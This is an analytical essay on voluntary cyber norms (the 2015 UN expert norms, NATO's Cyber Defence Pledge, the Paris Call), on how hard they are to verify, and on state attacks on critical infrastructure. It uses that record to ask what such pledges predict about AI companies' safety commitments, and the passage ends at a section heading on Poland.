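# What voluntary cyber norms achieved and what they predict for AI safety commitments

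## Voluntary pledges, verification and how to judge whether a pledge worked

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no court or treaty body can enforce. Governments have made several about their conduct in cyberspace since 2015, and companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, have made promises about safety since 2023. The cyber promises have the longer record. Evidence that they changed what states did would be some reason to expect the AI promises to have an effect too, while evidence that states mostly promised what they were going to do anyway would be a reason to discount the AI promises.

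Most of the record comes from three documents. In 2015 a UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) from 20 countries agreed on eleven norms, or shared expectations of proper conduct, for states' use of information technology. NATO's Cyber Defence Pledge of 2016 commits its members to strengthen the defences of their own networks and infrastructure. The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which the French president Emmanuel Macron launched in November 2018, sets out nine principles that states, companies and civil society groups can endorse. The United States and China also promised each other in 2015 not to hack companies for commercial gain, which is a useful comparison because only two parties were involved.

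### What a pledge can promise

A restraint pledge is a promise not to do something. One norm in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) is that a state should not harm the information systems of another state's emergency response teams, which handle cyber incidents. An action pledge is a promise to build or do something. In the NATO pledge, heads of government undertake to "allocate adequate resources nationally" to cyber defence. A reporting pledge is a promise to publish or share information. The UN experts came close to one when they recommended that states consider telling each other which infrastructure they regard as critical and which laws protect it.

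Some of these promises are easier to verify than others. A government that sets up a response team can show its staff and budget. Outsiders can check whether a promised document has been published, although the document may still be wrong. But a state keeps a pledge of restraint by not acting, so outsiders who see no intrusion cannot tell whether the state held back or its intrusion has not been found yet.

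Wording can also blur what signatories are promising. In the Paris Call text that the French Foreign Ministry published, supporters affirm their willingness to work together to "prevent" the theft of intellectual property by digital means. A government that kept stealing trade secrets would clearly violate the spirit of that sentence, but the sentence describes joint action against theft and doesn't include a promise by signatories to stop stealing.

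### Three ways for a promise to be unverifiable

Verification is an agreed way for others to check whether a promise is kept. In *Verification in Cyberspace*, Reinhold and Reuter (2024) describe it as a set of practical measures for observing, counting or monitoring specific things and comparing the results with the rules. For example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency seal equipment, install cameras and take samples of nuclear material. Such checks are usually part of treaties, but Reinhold and Reuter note that states can also attach them to non-binding agreements.

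People who call the cyber pledges unverifiable may mean that nobody agreed to any checking, which is true of both the UN norms and the Paris Call. *UN Norms*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds no agreed mechanism for verifying the norms. It describes a later voluntary checklist as a low baseline, with items as modest as acknowledging receipt of a message. The Paris Call's only provision for follow-up was that supporters would meet again the next year.

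They may mean instead that checking is technically hard, whatever the parties might agree. Missiles stay where they are long enough for someone to count them. Data does not: anyone can copy it perfectly, split it across several countries or move it in seconds. Inspectors who did find attack software would have learned little, as Reinhold and Reuter point out, because defenders use the same tools to test their own networks. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* reports on research in which experts saw no chance for verification, especially because it would have to be so intrusive. The researchers' advice was to ban certain actions and leave the tools alone. That moves the difficulty to finding out who acted, where the outlook is somewhat better. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that shared threat intelligence and forensic tools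 can in some cases monitor compliance well enough. (Checking has a similar cost in AI, where, according to War on the Rocks, each added measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information.)

A third possibility is that checking takes place but outsiders never see the results. NATO's members agreed in 2016 to an annual assessment against common metrics. When they strengthened the pledge in 2023, they added national goals but kept those goals secret, as The Record's *NATO allies' new cyber pledges to remain classified* reported. Allies can still privately press a member that falls behind, but the public cannot tell whether they do.

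### Why anyone keeps an unenforced promise

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman assumes that states are selfish and don't value law for its own sake, but still finds reasons for them to comply. Thompson summarises these as reciprocity (the fear that others will stop cooperating in return), retaliation (the fear of punishment) and reputation (the need to look trustworthy to future partners). All three look weaker for the cyber pledges than for a trade deal between two countries. *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, follows Guzman's book in observing that reciprocity and retaliation are not very effective among many parties. Reciprocity also depends on seeing what the other side does. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argues that in arms control, states rely on reciprocity because no outside body can force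 them to comply, and the temptation to cheat is harder to manage when they cannot easily verify one another's behaviour.

Reputation may hold up better, though an informal pledge puts less of it at risk. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, argue that a government stakes more on a treaty than on a general statement of policy, and that the political difficulty of ratifying a treaty deters most governments that do not intend to comply. The Paris Call needs no ratification, so by the same reasoning, signing it should reveal less about what a signatory intends to do.

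Pressure can also come from inside a country. *Competition and Restraint in Cyberspace* (Mazarr, Frederick and colleagues, 2022) concludes from norms in other fields that a norm can shape a state's behaviour even when its leaders openly disagree with it, because the norm changes what people at home and abroad expect of them. The NATO pledge may work partly in this way. Besch (2018), in *NATO's cyber pledge*, thought it could lend political legitimacy to officials already arguing for more spending on cyber defence.

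The most mundane explanation is that the promiser already meant to do what it promised. Compliance is conduct that matches the promise, and effect is the part of that conduct that the promise caused, so a pledge can have perfect compliance and no effect.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, use a story about school orchestras to explain the problem with judging agreements by compliance. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75 percent did any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district without cuts, counts few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her own orchestras had probably switched to easier pieces. States also choose their agreements, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that they chose easy ones. Downs and colleagues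 define the depth of cooperation as how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. One of their examples is the first US–Soviet agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States had none under construction.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. The best-known dispute concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, whose signatories promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, studied up to 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997. Among countries that would go on to sign, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before signature, so in those last years they already behaved like signatories. Von Stein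 concluded that the commitment had little effect of its own, because in her comparison whatever made a country willing to sign also made it likely to comply.

Simmons and Hopkins replied that a treaty can attract governments already willing to comply and still keep them complying when a bad year tempts them to renege. They also argued that compliance before signing did not undermine their case, since a government that plans to sign has good reason to change its policies first, and the treaty would then be responsible for some of that earlier change. By their reading, the original study found that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, while von Stein's method reduced the estimate to 13 points. They attributed most of the difference to how the two models handled time.

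Even the lower figure is above zero, so the sceptical case does not show that promises have no effect. But this was a binding treaty, with annual consultations and decades of yearly data on which countries had restrictions. The cyber pledges have nothing comparable, so estimates of their effect will be far rougher.

### Four questions for each pledge

Judging a pledge requires knowing what kind of promise the parties made, how they qualified it and how much it required them to change. A promise to continue existing behaviour is easy to keep, so keeping it is little evidence that the pledge worked.

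The known breaches of restraint pledges are only a minimum. Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues (2020) report in *Cyberspace and Geopolitics* that states reveal too little about their behaviour for anyone to measure adherence to cyber norms, or even to tell "aspirational norms" from those that states follow. Failure to comply can also have different causes. Downs and colleagues describe a rival "managerial" school of scholars who attribute most non-compliance to vague wording, lack of capacity or events outside a government's control, and seldom to deliberate cheating. The UN experts warned that developing countries might be unable to carry out some of the norms until they had the means.

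Nobody can observe what would have happened without a pledge, and all the substitutes are flawed. The trend from before the pledge is an unreliable baseline because those who made the pledge may have changed course in anticipation. Comparing signatories with non-signatories is also unreliable, since the two groups differed to begin with. Other causes often coincide with the pledge. Besch found it difficult to say how much of the allies' new spending came from the NATO pledge, because repeated cyber attacks had given them good reason to invest anyway.

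Who paid for a breach? If the violator paid nothing, the next government to consider a breach will have noticed.

### When breaking a promise pays

A simple calculation connects that last question to the problem of checking. A government that considers breaking a restraint pledge weighs what it would gain against what it can expect to lose. The threat of consequences deters it when

P(detected) × P(attributed) × P(answered) × penalty > gain

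Each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. Victims must first detect the operation, then attribute it, meaning work out who carried it out, and then someone must impose a penalty. Suppose the gain from breaking the promise is 10 and the penalty is 50, with a 0.5 chance that victims detect the breach, a 0.5 chance that they then attribute it and a 0.2 chance that anyone then imposes the penalty. The expected penalty is 2.5, which is less than the gain, so breaking the promise is worthwhile. The table varies these figures, all of which are illustrative.

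| Case | Detected | Attributed | Answered | Penalty | Expected cost | Against a gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50 | 2.5 | Breach pays |
| Likelier answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 50 | 10 | Break-even |
| Perfect detection | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50 | 5 | Breach pays |
| Perfect detection and attribution | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 50 | 10 | Break-even |
| Heavier penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 200 | 10 | Break-even |

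Because the terms multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the expected cost. No probability can exceed 1, so the smallest one can be increased by the largest factor. With these figures, perfect detection and perfect attribution together would raise the expected cost no more than increasing the probability of a response from 0.2 to 0.8.

Iklé (1960) made this point about arms control in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, arguing that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if they also fear that the consequences will outweigh the gains. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recalls that Iklé expected little of world opinion because "memory is so short". Iklé also doubted responses that only restore the situation from before the agreement, and the formula supports this doubt. In the example, a penalty that only cancels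 the gain is 10, so the expected cost is below 10 unless detection, attribution and a response are all certain.

The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, had problems with both detecting violations and responding to them. Downs and colleagues cite Robert Kaufman's finding that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics held back its response to those it knew about or suspected. In agreements with many parties, some may also care too little about a violation to respond. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's.

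All of this gets harder as promises become more demanding, because there is more to gain by breaking them. In a model of two countries with tariffs of 100 percent, Downs and colleagues find that the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent. Even the threat of endless punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. To deter a violation, the penalty must be at least as large as the violator's gain, however much or little the violation hurt the victim.

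The formula leaves out shame, which can restrain a government that nobody would ever punish, and habit, which leads officials to follow a rule because their predecessors did, without making the calculation. A would-be violator also acts on the probabilities he believes, which may be far from the true ones. Abram and Antonia Chayes, leading figures in the managerial school, argued that a high chance of being found out lowers the expected benefit of a violation even if no sanction follows. This seems especially true of hacking, because a victim who finds the intruder can often shut him out.

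The terms are also not independent. The Chayeses warned that retaliation can set off a long series of counter-retaliations, and a government that fears this may prefer to let a breach pass. Governments might therefore be less likely to impose a penalty of 200 than one of 50, which would remove some of the benefit in the table's last row. The calculation also assumes that the promiser can comply. If a country fails to meet an action pledge because it has too few trained people, a heavier penalty will not produce them, and the managerial school's remedy of money and technical help makes more sense.

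## The eleven UN norms of 2015 and what states did to carry them out

Russia first raised cyber security at the United Nations in 1998, when it proposed a binding agreement. According to RUSI's analysis of the norms, the proposal won no consensus, and Russia then suggested that small groups of government experts study the matter. The first group, formed in 2004, failed because of American opposition. A second recommended in 2010 that states discuss norms, and a third agreed in 2013 that international law applies to states' use of information technology.

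The fourth group wrote the eleven norms. Its 20 members included the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France alongside countries such as Ghana, Pakistan and Belarus, and they met for four one-week sessions between July 2014 and June 2015. They worked by consensus, so any member could block a sentence. Russia and China argued that naming the law of armed conflict would legitimise war in cyberspace, and they kept it out of the norms. The report's section on international law did include four of that law's principles (humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction), but without identifying their source.

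Later in 2015, the General Assembly welcomed the report without a vote and called on every member state to be guided by it (Kastelic 2026, *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*).

The next group met in 2016 and 2017 but could not agree on a report, because the experts disagreed over how international law applies. The American expert, Michele Markoff, wanted the text to confirm that states may answer cyber attacks with countermeasures or in self-defence, and that the laws of war apply. Cuba's expert objected that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. The 2015 group had avoided much the same dispute by not naming the laws of war in its report.

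The talks then split in 2018, when the General Assembly approved two rival resolutions (Marconi and Greco, 2025, *Regulating Cyberspace*). The American one created a sixth expert group, with 25 members, and the Russian one created an Open-ended Working Group (OEWG), which any member state could join. Both bodies reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms, so by then every UN member had endorsed them in a forum it could take part in. Kastelic finds no record of any state explicitly opposing the norms.

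### Three prohibitions and eight positive commitments

*A UN Effect* (Pawlak and Rupp, 2026), a study of how the European Union carries out the norms, classes three of the eleven as prohibitions and eight as positive commitments. The table follows that division and labels each norm with its letter from the United Nations report.

| Norm | What states should do | Kind of pledge |
|---|---|---|
| c | Not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts | Restraint in wording, largely action in practice |
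| f | Not damage or impair critical infrastructure in breach of international law | Restraint |
| k | Not harm another state's emergency response teams, or use their own for malicious activity abroad | Restraint |
| a | Cooperate on security and on preventing harmful practices | Action |
| b | Consider all relevant information after an incident, including how hard attribution is | Action |
| d | Consider how best to cooperate against criminal and terrorist use | Action |
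| e | Respect UN resolutions on human rights and privacy online | Action, with some restraint |
| g | Protect their own critical infrastructure | Action |
| h | Respond to appropriate requests for help when critical infrastructure is under attack | Action |
| i | Take reasonable steps to secure supply chains and seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools | Action |
| j | Encourage responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities and share remedies | Action and reporting |

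Norm c is an awkward case because it is mostly a promise to act. The United Nations expert group explained in 2021 that a government which learns of a wrongful act coming from its territory should take reasonable steps to investigate and end it. The group does not expect governments to monitor everything that crosses their networks, and a government that lacks the means can ask for help. States also disagree about whether the norm is voluntary. The Netherlands, for one, regards this kind of diligence as a legal obligation, while Israel treats it as a voluntary norm.

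The pledges to act are loosely worded. Under norms b and d, states need only "consider" things, so a government could hardly commit a clear breach of norm b. Much of the rest depends on what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". Only norms f and k are wholly about restraint, and norm k protects a small set of targets.

### What the infrastructure norm leaves open

Norm f covers cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its service to the public, but only where the activity is contrary to the responsible state's "obligations under international law". The summary at the front of the 2015 report restates the norm without this condition, so anyone who reads only the summary will think the experts promised more than they did.

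The experts also wrote in their introduction to the norms that norms are not meant to prohibit anything international law allows. The United Nations working group repeated this on behalf of all members in 2021. Taken literally, this means norm f forbids only what was already illegal, so it has almost no depth in Downs and colleagues' sense.

That may be slightly unfair. States disagree about what the law forbids when a cyber operation falls short of an armed attack, and a norm that singles out infrastructure at least helps them predict where others are likely to object. The 2021 working group described the norms as guidance on responsible behaviour in addition to the law. But because of the qualifier, a victim that accuses another state of breaching norm f is, strictly, also accusing it of breaking international law, which is a heavier charge and one that the accused can dispute on legal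 grounds.

The word "critical" is also open to interpretation. Under the 2021 guidance, each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical, and the examples given include energy, water, health care, finance and elections. An attacker may therefore not know, or may claim not to know, that a state considers a target critical. Pawlak and Rupp suggest that the sectors named in EU law could serve as a rough guide where a state has not published a list of its critical infrastructure.

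The norm covers almost no espionage, because someone who copies the plans of a power station damages nothing and interrupts no service. The omission was deliberate. RUSI notes that UN negotiators routinely exclude espionage from discussion and that no major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations.

Planting hidden access for later use is a more serious gap, because a state can use the same access for spying now and sabotage in a crisis. Norm f applies to activity that damages or impairs infrastructure, and dormant code has not yet done either. Counting the work of rebuilding a compromised network as impairment would stretch the text. RUSI's analysis proposes a new norm under which states would refrain in peacetime from placing malware on each other's infrastructure for later disruption, which suggests that norm f does not clearly cover the practice.

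RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, a collection of short essays by people who followed the talks, describes an exchange between American and Chinese delegates in February 2025. The American delegation condemned China for "wide-scale pre-positioning" on critical infrastructure networks. China's delegate responded by asking the United States to assure the world that it had never done the same.

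In wartime, what norm f forbids depends largely on its qualifier. The law of armed conflict allows attacks on military objectives if the harm to civilians is not excessive, and a power grid that supplies an army can be such an objective. If the attack is lawful, norm f does not forbid it. Norm k's text has no such qualifier, but the experts' general statement about lawful action applies to it as well.

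### What governments did at home

In 2021 the working group recommended that states survey their own efforts to carry out the norms. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) runs a voluntary questionnaire to help them do this. Ghana and South Korea told other delegations that the questionnaire had helped them make policy. Public reporting has gone poorly. In five years, Czechia is the only UN member to have published its answers, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how many governments have filled in the questionnaire.

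A few governments have described their efforts in other ways. Australia, Canada, South Korea and Britain published papers in 2019 or 2020 linking domestic measures to particular norms. Russia published one in 2021 using a different list of norms. Twelve EU countries wrote jointly about norm c in 2024, but none of them has published an account of how it carries out all eleven. Regional bodies have been more active recently. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a checklist for its members in February 2025, and the African Union is working on guidelines.

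The more concrete work concerns institutions. In 2015 the experts recommended that each state set up a national response team or name an organisation to do the job. Pawlak and Rupp explain that a government with no technical body to receive reports and analyse incidents can hardly investigate an attack, warn a neighbour or ask for help. The EU pays for projects that strengthen such teams in Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia. But the idea predates the norms. Norm k protects response teams from attack, so plainly many states already had them.

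The 2015 experts also recommended a directory of people to call in a serious incident. States set one up only under the second working group, which ran from 2021 to 2025. In its analysis of the norms, RUSI doubts that this does much for peace, because most of the states exchanging information are unlikely to attack each other. The directory is more useful under norm c, where a victim needs to know whom to notify in the country the attack is coming from.

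Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts 37 states, about a fifth of UN members, that have published a national position on how international law applies in cyberspace. The African Union and the EU each issued a common position in 2024, so the number of governments that have endorsed one is higher. These positions matter for the norms because norm f forbids only what international law forbids. A state that has never explained how it interprets the law has therefore left unclear what it thinks norm f commits it to.

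### The European Union as the best-documented case

Pawlak and Rupp looked for EU laws, policies and institutions that serve the aim of each norm, and found 55 activities. They counted any measure that fitted a norm's aim, whether or not it was adopted for that reason, so their study measures compliance. It is partial because it leaves out everything the member states do on their own.

They found implementation most robust where EU law defines duties, assigns an authority to check compliance and provides for enforcement. This is the case for critical infrastructure, data protection, supply chains and the handling of software vulnerabilities. Data protection, for example, has independent supervisors in every member state and a European board that can issue binding decisions when they disagree. The UN norm on privacy has no such bodies. Power companies and hospitals act because of the law and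 its inspectors, and probably few of the people who comply have heard of the norm.

The EU has done much less to carry out the prohibitions. For norm f, the study lists the naming of critical sectors, a declaration on international law, and strategy and cooperation on cyber defence. None of these would stop a member state's military hackers from attacking a foreign power grid. The EU has little say over such operations because national security is the responsibility of its member states. Its good record is almost all on action pledges, so it shouldn't be read as evidence of restraint.

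EU officials rarely mention the UN norms when they make cyber policy, so it is unclear whether the norms caused any of this. Pawlak and Rupp suggest that the norms may have had a limited effect, or that officials may have absorbed them so deeply that they no longer need to mention them. It is hard to see what would disprove the second reading, since it counts silence as success.

Some of the EU's measures began before the 2015 norms. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which all EU members have joined and which is central to how the EU meets norm d, dates from 2001. The European Commission proposed its general data protection law in 2012 and its first network security directive in 2013, before the 2015 group had met. Five of that group's 20 experts came from countries then in the EU. Pawlak and Rupp use "alignment" for cases where states that helped to shape the norms had carried their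 existing practice over to the international level, and much of the EU's record looks like that. Many of the 55 activities came after 2015, but ransomware and the spread of digital services would have been reason enough for most of them.

The norms may have mattered more in countries that started with less cyber security capacity. For example, EU experts supported Malaysia's cyber security agency while the country was preparing its Cyber Security Act of 2024. But Pawlak and Rupp find that the design of the EU's assistance programmes only partly reflects the UN norms.

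### The working group's final report and the permanent mechanism

The second OEWG had a mandate both to carry out the existing norms and, if necessary, to write more. Delegations spoke on the subject more than 800 times in eleven sessions, mostly repeating the same argument about whether to write new norms. A majority of those who spoke wanted to concentrate on the existing norms, while Russia, Iran, Cuba and a few others wanted new norms or a binding treaty. Russia argued that voluntary norms benefit only the states with the most advanced capabilities, and Iran and Cuba complained that a group of 20 had written the existing ones. Canada, Germany and the United States, among others, answered that the real problem was that states were not complying with the rules they already had.

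A weak state gets little protection from a promise that a strong state can break without penalty. But a treaty would not make breaches easier to detect, and according to RUSI's analysis, Russia wanted one to constrain the United States in a military technology where Russia was far behind.

States proposed dozens of new norms. China wanted companies not to install backdoors in their products, Russia wanted a norm against information campaigns that interfere in other countries' affairs, and South Africa suggested one on AI-powered attacks. None won consensus. States left the chair's checklist of practical steps for carrying out the existing eleven norms out of the final report, as part of a compromise over how to refer to new norms. They had asked for the checklist in 2023 and had a draft by 2024, but Cuba and Iran opposed it, and Russia, Egypt and the United States had reservations. The report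 commits states to keep working on it.

States adopted that report by consensus on 11 July 2025, according to Meyer (2026) in *Global Cyber Security*. The report contains nothing on the working group's debates about attribution or human rights. Its main achievement is to replace temporary groups with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which the General Assembly then endorsed. All member states can take part in the body's annual plenary sessions. It has one thematic group for general cyber security problems and another for capacity-building (training and technical help for countries that need it). The Global Mechanism decides by consensus, and a single state can still exclude a company or civil society group without giving a reason.

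At the first meeting, in March 2026, Russia and Iran asked for changes to the agenda. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* records that delegates left without agreeing on it or on who should lead the thematic groups. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* reports that by the first full session in July, delegates had adopted the agenda without objection and the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, had confirmed four people to lead the groups. The groups are due to hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December 2026.

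None of the three largest powers seems to have changed its position much. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account of the July session, reports that the Russian delegation pressed for legally binding agreements and improvements to the contact directory. Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026) reports that Russia's main worry is the use of technology to undermine sovereignty and interfere in states' internal affairs, a different problem from attacks on power grids.

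China has been less categorical. Its delegates told the working group that states could write new norms while carrying out the old ones, and called for an impartial international body to attribute attacks. But China signed a joint statement with Russia, Iran and others on the final report, and Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* places it on Russia's side in the March dispute over who should lead the thematic groups. The United States argued against a treaty into the later sessions of the working group and wanted states to comply with existing norms, but its reservations about the checklist show that it was also wary of making those norms too detailed.

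### Stalled, or a common vocabulary?

RUSI's analysis calls the 2015 agreement the high point of the UN talks. No norms have been added since. The analysis attributes this partly to the talks' narrow scope, as crime was handled in a different part of the UN, espionage was off limits, and warfare was discussed only in general terms. It also cites a lack of fear, since no cyber attack has had an effect comparable to the Cuban missile crisis, which frightened the United States and the Soviet Union into decades of arms control. Meanwhile, perhaps fifty countries have acquired offensive cyber capabilities. Marconi and Greco repeat a blunter criticism, that norms are largely ineffective when states aren't held accountable for breaking them.

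Louise Marie Hurel, in RUSI's collection of essays, thinks that critics of this kind misjudge what diplomats are trying to do. Diplomats build up a stock of agreed language, and each new document that refers to it makes it harder for states to disown. Her example is ransomware, which states listed in the working group's 2023 report after an attack crippled government ministries in Costa Rica in 2022. By listing it, they accepted that it was a matter of international security. Outside the UN, France and Czechia have each cited the norms when publicly blaming another state for an attack.

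The number of new norms is a bad test, because most governments did not want to add to the eleven. But agreement on restraint has stalled. The text on restraint was weak to begin with, and the governments with the most to give up have shown no interest in strengthening it. The critics are right about that, and the new permanent mechanism, which decides by consensus, is unlikely to change it soon. Global Partners Digital (2026), a civil society organisation, sees a clear risk that the mechanism will meet the frustrations that hindered the working group.

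The common vocabulary has limited value. With it, a victim doesn't first have to argue that hospitals or power stations deserve protection, and allies may be readier to join a complaint. In the earlier calculation of when a state gains from breaking a norm, this would raise the probability of a response but not the size of the penalty.

New response teams and working phone numbers help victims notice and trace attacks, whether or not the norms led states to set them up. In Europe, most of this capacity would probably exist without the norms. The case that the norms mattered is stronger in countries that had few institutions in 2015 and have since had help building them, though whoever paid for the training there deserves at least as much credit.

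## Attacks on critical infrastructure after the UN norms

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly called on every state to be guided by the new norms, hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine. They had taken over workstations at three regional power companies and used them to open circuit breakers at about 30 substations. They then erased files to slow the repairs and flooded a call centre with fake calls so customers could not get through. The UK government's *UK condemns Russia's GRU over Georgia cyber-attacks* reports that 230,000 people lost power for between one and six hours. Crews restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

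A Russian expert had helped write norm f, against damaging critical infrastructure. According to Lawfare's summary of a later US indictment, the hackers sent their phishing emails in the spring of 2015, while the expert group was still at work.

The table lists this attack with the best-known later cases. Most concern norm f, but Colonial Pipeline concerns norm c, under which states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts.

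| Event | Damage | Who blamed whom, and when | Norm | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | 230,000 people without power for up to six hours | Ukraine blamed Russia within days; Britain (February 2020) and the US (October 2020) named the GRU | f | Russia denied it |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv without power for an hour | Britain and the US named the GRU on the same dates | f | Russia denied it |
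| NotPetya, June 2017 | About $10 billion worldwide | Britain, the US and others blamed Russia in February 2018 | f, i | The Kremlin called the charge groundless and "Russophobic" |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Main East Coast fuel pipeline shut for about five days | The FBI named a criminal gang, DarkSide, within days | c | Putin denied any state role |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of satellite modems disabled | The EU, Britain, the US and others blamed Russia in May 2022 | f | Russia denies all such operations |
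| Volt Typhoon, disclosed May 2023 | No known disruption | The US and four allies blamed China at once | f, doubtfully | China called it disinformation |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Ruined controllers, one turbine stopped, no customers cut off | The EU and Britain named the FSB in July 2026 | f | Russia denies all such operations |

### Blackouts, NotPetya and Viasat

In the second Ukrainian attack, the hackers used software that could issue commands in the grid's control language, so they did not have to click on breakers one at a time. The security company Dragos later concluded that they had also tried to disable the relays that protect equipment from surges, which could have caused lasting physical damage, but failed because of an error in their code. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* attributes both blackouts to officers of the GRU, Russia's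 military intelligence service.

Both blackouts look like clear breaches of norm f, even though the norm forbids only what international law forbids and Russia and Ukraine were already fighting in eastern Ukraine by then. Russia denied being a party to that war, so it could hardly defend the blackouts under the law of war, and cutting off homes for a few hours had no obvious military purpose.

NotPetya is harder to judge. In June 2017 the same GRU unit hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it then spread by itself. It permanently scrambled the data on each computer and displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the data. It hit Ukrainian banks, ministries and power companies, as well as the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and many others abroad. *The Dynamics of Restraint*, a master's thesis at Leiden University (Herrmann 2023), cites an estimate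 of more than $10 billion in losses. The Justice Department counts nearly $1 billion in losses for just three victims, one of which ran hospitals in Pennsylvania.

Norm f covers intentional damage. Russia fairly clearly meant NotPetya to do damage in Ukraine, but it probably did not mean to disable hospitals in Pennsylvania. A government that releases self-spreading malware can therefore claim that it never meant to hit its most sympathetic foreign victims. NotPetya also spread through a trusted supplier. Under norm i, states should help secure supply chains, but the wording is too loose for anyone to prove a breach.

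About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers erased the memory of modems that connected customers to a satellite run by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces used the network, and British officials thought the Ukrainian military was the main target. Of the cases in the table, the Viasat attack has the best claim to be lawful, since a military communications link is a legitimate target in war. The attack also cut off households in several other European countries and disabled the remote controls of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, though the turbines kept turning. The governments that condemned the attack did not publish an analysis of whether this collateral harm was excessive, which would have made the attack unlawful.

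### Access without damage

In May 2023 Microsoft and the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand disclosed that Chinese state hackers had broken into American infrastructure, including on Guam, a Pacific island with large US bases. Microsoft calls the group Volt Typhoon. In February 2024 US agencies said the group had entered communications, energy, transport and water networks, had kept access to some of them for at least five years, and was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis.

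The agencies inferred this purpose mostly from the choice of targets, since a water utility holds few secrets worth stealing. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), published by the European technology think tank Interface, agrees that later disruption can be the only goal of such intrusions. It also warns that outsiders often cannot tell spying from preparation for sabotage, and that the goal can change during an operation. It suggests examining the tools, because code that can wipe data or malware written for industrial machinery points to sabotage. That test does not help much here, because Volt Typhoon mostly used administrative programs already installed on its victims' machines.

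China's foreign ministry called the 2023 disclosure a disinformation campaign, and a Chinese government agency later accused the United States of inventing the group. But in April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had come close to admitting the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva, and that the Americans present took their remarks as a warning over Taiwan. If the Americans understood them correctly, China values the access because it can use it to threaten the damage that norm f forbids.

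China is probably not the only state doing this. Interface's list of similar operations includes malware in the Russian power grid, meant to activate under certain conditions if Russia interfered in elections. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States was placing code in that grid. So China and the United States, which both helped write norm f, have probably prepared to do what it forbids, though neither has clearly broken it.

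The United States has continued to act against these campaigns. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) describes an August operation against another campaign, in which hackers had used compromised internet-connected devices for years to reach key sectors and federal agencies.

### What an operator cannot learn from the norms

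Norm f protects only critical infrastructure, and many states keep secret what they count as critical. Germany publishes its definition, but Interface notes that it covers only some hospitals. A military hacker who checked a planned operation against norm f and German law could therefore conclude that disabling a small hospital was not irresponsible, even though patients might die.

More rules don't necessarily help. An American air force operator on a NATO mission would have roughly 300 pages of doctrine to read. The *Tallinn Manual*, a scholarly work on how international law applies to cyber operations, is clear on some points. For example, it treats an agent who plants malware from a USB stick while on another state's territory as violating that state's sovereignty. But it doesn't help the victim decide whether the violation deserves a response, and a victim may reasonably ignore a violation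 that only served ordinary espionage.

Interface instead proposes seven "red flags": physical injury or death, widespread psychological harm, interference in domestic politics, physical disruption, preparing to disrupt civilian services, preparing a military battlefield, and losing control of an operation. The flags depend mainly on effects. An outage that is tolerable in Rome on a mild autumn afternoon may kill people in Kyiv in midwinter, so an operator should consider the season as well as the target. NotPetya would raise the flag for losing control, whatever its makers intended.

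The proposal is much more usable than norm f, but it also requires more of states. Several operations by Western states would raise a flag, and the governments that ran them have not offered to stop. The proposal is based on 34 interviews, a survey with 29 respondents and a workshop. Participants came largely from a transatlantic network of experts, so the proposal provides little evidence of what Russian or Chinese planners would accept.

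### Poland, and the attacks of 2026

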